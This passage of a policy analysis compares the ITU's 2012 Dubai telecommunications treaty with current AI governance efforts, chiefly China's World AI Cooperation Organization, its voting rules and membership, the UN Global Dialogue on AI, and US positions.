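The contrast with 2012 is partly due to the different kinds of meeting. WCIT-12 had to produce a treaty, while a Plenipotentiary Conference mostly passes resolutions about what the ITU should do. Governments have long been able to agree on such resolutions, including ones about the internet. The Internet Society lists standing resolutions on domain names, internet policy and the move to IPv6, a newer system that provides far more internet addresses. Delegates at these conferences also tend to drop whatever they cannot agree on, so a consensus text may leave out the hardest questions.

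Still, AI is more contentious than IPv6. One explanation for the agreement in Doha is that the tasks agreed there give the ITU no power over AI developers. The EU's position fits this explanation well. It instructed its negotiators to reject a new treaty conference but to support the ITU's AI work "within its mandate", such as the AI for Good summits. The Internet Society similarly welcomes ITU studies of AI if they keep to technical matters and do not duplicate work elsewhere.

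A proposal for binding rules on AI fared worse. Richard Hill, a former ITU official who took part in the latest review of the ITRs, suggested treaty duties for states concerning AI in international telecommunications. States would have to ensure that the builders of such systems were accountable for their outputs and that AI never had full autonomous control of critical infrastructure. His text appears in the ITU report only as an individual statement in the annex. This is weak evidence that the group opposed AI duties in particular, because it could not agree on much else either.

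Governments have sometimes disagreed even over measures that grant no power. Resolution 3 gave the ITU no power, but it helped break up the Dubai conference. The AI mandate failed in 2018 even though Western governments were among those asking for it. The United States also rejects the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is a forum for discussion.

Resolution 3 and the UN dialogue both concern who should make the rules. The priorities reported from Doha contain nothing on AI comparable to Resolution 3's "equal role" for all governments. A government can support a training programme in Nairobi or a standard for secure AI systems without conceding anything about who should regulate the companies that build them. States that want an intergovernmental body for AI can also turn to the one China founded in July. This seems a better explanation than the lack of power alone, although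 the full text of the Doha resolutions could complicate it.

The ITU's technical work may still affect developers. Suppose the ITU publishes a standard for identifying AI agents on a network and Kenya requires every agent sold there to follow it. An American company would have to comply or leave the Kenyan market. But Kenya would be using authority it already has, and neither Kenya nor the ITU could make Sweden adopt the rule.

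## Is China's AI organization the body it could not get for the internet?

China proposed an international organization for the internet in 2003 and never got one. For AI, it published its principles, promised to help developing countries, and then founded an organization with the states that wanted to join, without waiting for a conference of every government to agree.

### From principles to an organization

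Xi Jinping, China's president, proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Two of its principles laid the ground for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. The principles are that countries should respect national sovereignty in the use of AI and that they should develop AI as a global public good within the UN framework.

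China then took these ideas to the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty (Arindrajit Basu, *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The resolution came from a group of 80 countries and UN bodies, led by China and Zambia, that also runs seminars on AI.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organization, WAICO, at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He said that AI governance was fragmented and that countries needed a framework of rules with broad support, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The conference adopted a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Its thirteen points cover safety, data standards, computing infrastructure and sustainable development, and it calls the UN the "main channel" for governing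 AI. Basu found that the WAICO proposal contained little practical detail.

Sovereignty is still part of the programme, but much of what China offers is practical. The day after WAICO was founded, Xi announced training for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and a weather-warning system that uses AI. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, lists these promises in the institute's collection of expert comments, *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026).

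### What the founding states signed

Representatives of 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to an article-by-article analysis by the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), the agreement covers only civilian AI. WAICO is to help members train people, cooperate on research and build open-source software. It is also to match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, and to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

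If Zambia's health ministry wanted software that reads chest X-rays, WAICO could put it in touch with a Chinese supplier and train hospital staff. Members might later agree on a common way to test such software, and only that last step would resemble rule-making.

A Council of the member states makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. In an organization of 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision if all of them voted. A two-thirds threshold would not have blocked the clause on access in Dubai, which passed with 70 percent of the votes cast.

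Any state may apply to join, and the Council approves applications. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. That seems doubtful, since none of the functions he lists is a power to give orders to governments or companies. A member that disliked a rule could also leave with a year's notice.

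Wolfgang Kleinwächter points out in his bulletin for DENIC that the agreement gives non-state representatives no role. The Council may admit observers, but SESEC mentions only non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as candidates. Companies and individuals may give money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's aims. An AI company could therefore pay for a training centre in Addis Ababa without having any formal say in what the centre taught, which is less of a role than companies have even in the ITU.

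Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), and the total reached 38 by the end of August. China calls all of them founding members, but for now they are only signatories, because the agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to do so and described WAICO as still being set up (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). So the agreement was apparently not yet in force in early November.

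Magliveras worries about what happens if few other states follow. He calculates that with three members, two would make a quorum and one vote could decide for everyone. That could happen only if the other state present abstained, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. His broader point holds, since an organization with three members would hardly be global.

### Dubai and Shanghai compared

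| | The treaty revised in Dubai | The WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | States, with one vote each | States, by consensus or a two-thirds vote |
| Legal force | Binds the states that accept it | Binds the states that ratify it, mainly to support an organization |
| Existing system | ICANN and the IETF already ran the internet's core functions | No body runs AI in a comparable way |
| What it governs | International telecommunications, including network security and spam | Cooperation on civilian AI, including training, technology and standards |
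| Who stays out | 55 of the 144 states entitled to sign, including the United States, the EU members and India | Most states so far, including the United States, the EU members and India |

The third row matters most. Russia's 2012 proposal would have given governments a claim to ICANN's job of assigning names and addresses. AI has no equivalent of the internet's root zone file, and a company training a model in California needs nothing from an international body, so WAICO has no such function to take over. Other bodies also already have rules or guidance on AI. The EU has its AI Act, the Council of Europe has a treaty on AI and human rights, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has had a recommendation on AI since 2019.

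Governments run WAICO, as China wanted for the internet, but WAICO lacks the power that an internet organization could have had. With control of the domain name system's root, such an organization could have refused a country's request for a new domain. WAICO can refuse a state membership or help, which matters only to states that want them.

Staying out means something different in each case, which the last row does not show. In Dubai, governments that disliked the text already belonged to the ITU, and the treaty would appear under a UN agency's name whether or not they signed, so refusing was a public act. WAICO binds only the states that join it, so outsiders have no text to refuse and can simply stay away.

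This makes a dramatic split less likely, but it also removes a check. The American and European delegations in Dubai got "sending party pays" and the term "cybersecurity" out of the treaty before they refused to sign it. They will not be in Shanghai to weaken a WAICO standard on, say, how an AI system should treat politically sensitive material. Only a member, such as Brazil or Kenya, could do that.

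On the other hand, WAICO's decisions will carry less authority outside the organization. Kramer feared in 2012 that governments would cite the ITU treaty as a global norm. Governments would find it harder to present a WAICO guideline that way while most states have not joined.

### Are these the same states that signed in Dubai?

WAICO is partly the body China could not get for the internet. SESEC lists 37 members, all but the latest: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. China, Russia, Iran, Brazil and Indonesia signed the treaty in Dubai, as did the Arab members (Algeria, Oman and Sudan). Most of the African states that went to Dubai also signed. The obvious exception is Kenya, which did not sign the treaty but was among the first 29 states to sign up to WAICO.

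The overlap looks weaker as a share of the Dubai signatories. WAICO has 38 members, and one of them, Kenya, did not sign in Dubai, so at most 37 of the 89 signatories, or 42 percent, can have joined. Mexico, Turkey, South Korea and Egypt signed in 2012 but are not on SESEC's list. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also missing, which is more surprising because both had backed the joint text that contained most of Russia's internet proposal.

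Even a perfect match would not prove that the members share China's view of the state. Governments sign such agreements for many reasons, and this one places few burdens on them. Ethiopia's technology ministry explained the country's membership as a commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, would be unlikely to report any misgivings, but the explanation is believable for a country that needs technology.

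Kenya also does not fit a simple division into camps. It belongs to WAICO but is hosting the December 2026 meeting of the IGF, a multistakeholder forum. Brazil did something similar in 2014, when it hosted NETmundial less than two years after signing in Dubai.

Six of WAICO's first 29 signatories, including Russia and Kazakhstan, belong to the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), which wants a new ITU treaty conference. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonizing technical standards first among WAICO's functions, whereas Ethiopia's ministry stressed technology cooperation. The RCC and the ministry may want different organizations.

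SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the organization's 37 members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population, but adds that most of them have limited technological capabilities. A similar dispute arose in 2012, when the ITU's secretary-general pointed to population and his critics to economic output. Economic output probably matters more for AI, at least while a few companies in the United States and China build the strongest models.

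### The United States then and now

In Dubai the United States defended ICANN and the IETF, which already worked. It has no equivalent institutions to defend for AI, and it now rejects a UN process far weaker than the treaty it refused in 2012.

That process has two parts, and the General Assembly settled the terms of both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and gives governments evidence, much as the UN's climate panel does. Its chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's first report, published on 1 July 2026, describes a dilemma in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may be too late to act by the time they have it.

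The other part, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Participants looked for common ground on testing, risks and standards, especially for protecting children. Many wanted humans to keep the final decision in areas such as policing, health care and war. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can produce binding law, as Magliveras notes. The US government rejects the Dialogue, even though it has a session for companies and civil society, which makes it more like the IGF than like the Dubai conference.

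American officials have been promoting their country's technology instead. Basu quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, as saying at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." He meant everything from chips upwards. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan treats diplomacy mainly as a way to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Early in 2026 the administration also left the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online.

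The United States works with other governments on AI, but in groups it can choose. It leads Pax Silica, a partnership on the AI supply chain that now has 25 member states. Kleinwächter reports that some commentators see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. It may have become one, but China set out WAICO's principles in 2023, before Pax Silica existed. In September 2026 the United States also announced an AI dialogue with China, so its objection to the UN's AI dialogue can't be that governments should not discuss AI.

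The American position is reasonable. If no international body has to run AI, the United States gives up little by staying away from talks that might end in rules for its companies. Developing countries may also gain more from a good American model than from a seat in Geneva. But the developing countries that brought practical problems to Dubai are still looking for help, and China has now built an organization to offer it. Blablová adds that sudden changes in US policy, including on foreign access to Anthropic's models, could make China look like the steadier partner.

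### Will WAICO spread China's norms?

Chinese officials describe WAICO as a way to widen access to AI and support the UN. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi called it an answer to "the call of the Global South", and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. Xinhua also quoted Guterres as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", but left out his next remark, included in Kleinwächter's bulletin, that the Global Dialogue had already built that table. Guterres was welcoming WAICO while keeping the main negotiation at the UN.

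Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, is more pessimistic in the CEIAS collection. He thinks WAICO can be useful to China without replacing any other forum. It can train officials, coordinate research and help set standards until a state-centred approach seems normal, and its members can then argue for that approach at the UN. Two months before WAICO was founded, Basu similarly expected China to use it to build agreement among a smaller group and then coordinate the group's positions at the UN.

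This is plausible because the General Assembly also gives each state one vote, and 38 votes are a good start. But Caster is describing what WAICO could do, and it has done almost nothing yet. He concedes that China's leadership in AI governance is still more aspiration than fact.

Blablová doubts that norms are the right place to start. She sees WAICO mostly as a way to group projects that China was already running with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread mainly through Chinese infrastructure and models rather than through documents, if they spread at all. Basu gives an example. A Chinese company's language model might censor material about the right to protest wherever people used it. A school in Senegal could end up with that restriction because the model was cheap, even though Senegal's government had never voted for such a rule. WAICO might speed this up by introducing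 buyers to sellers, but it would happen without WAICO too.

Basu predicted in May 2026 that developing countries would not align with China wholesale. They had not backed its new institutions, he wrote, and the record of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy suggested that they would keep taking what was useful from every side. The claim about institutions is out of date, since 38 states have now signed. His prediction that countries would take from every side has held up better, because a state can sign up to a programme of training and technology and still buy American chips, attend the UN Dialogue and adopt a law modelled on Europe's. A better test will come when the Council first votes on a standard that touches on censorship or surveillance, and Brazil, Kenya and South Africa have to take sides.

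Basu draws his lessons from China's cyber diplomacy in general and does not mention the Dubai conference. Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) do not mention it either in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and draw on the World Summit on the Information Society instead. They credit that summit with including people from outside government and not pursuing a global treaty, and they want the UN Dialogue to do the same. They also fault it for producing few tangible results. That lack of results is a large part of why developing countries took their complaints to the ITU in 2012.
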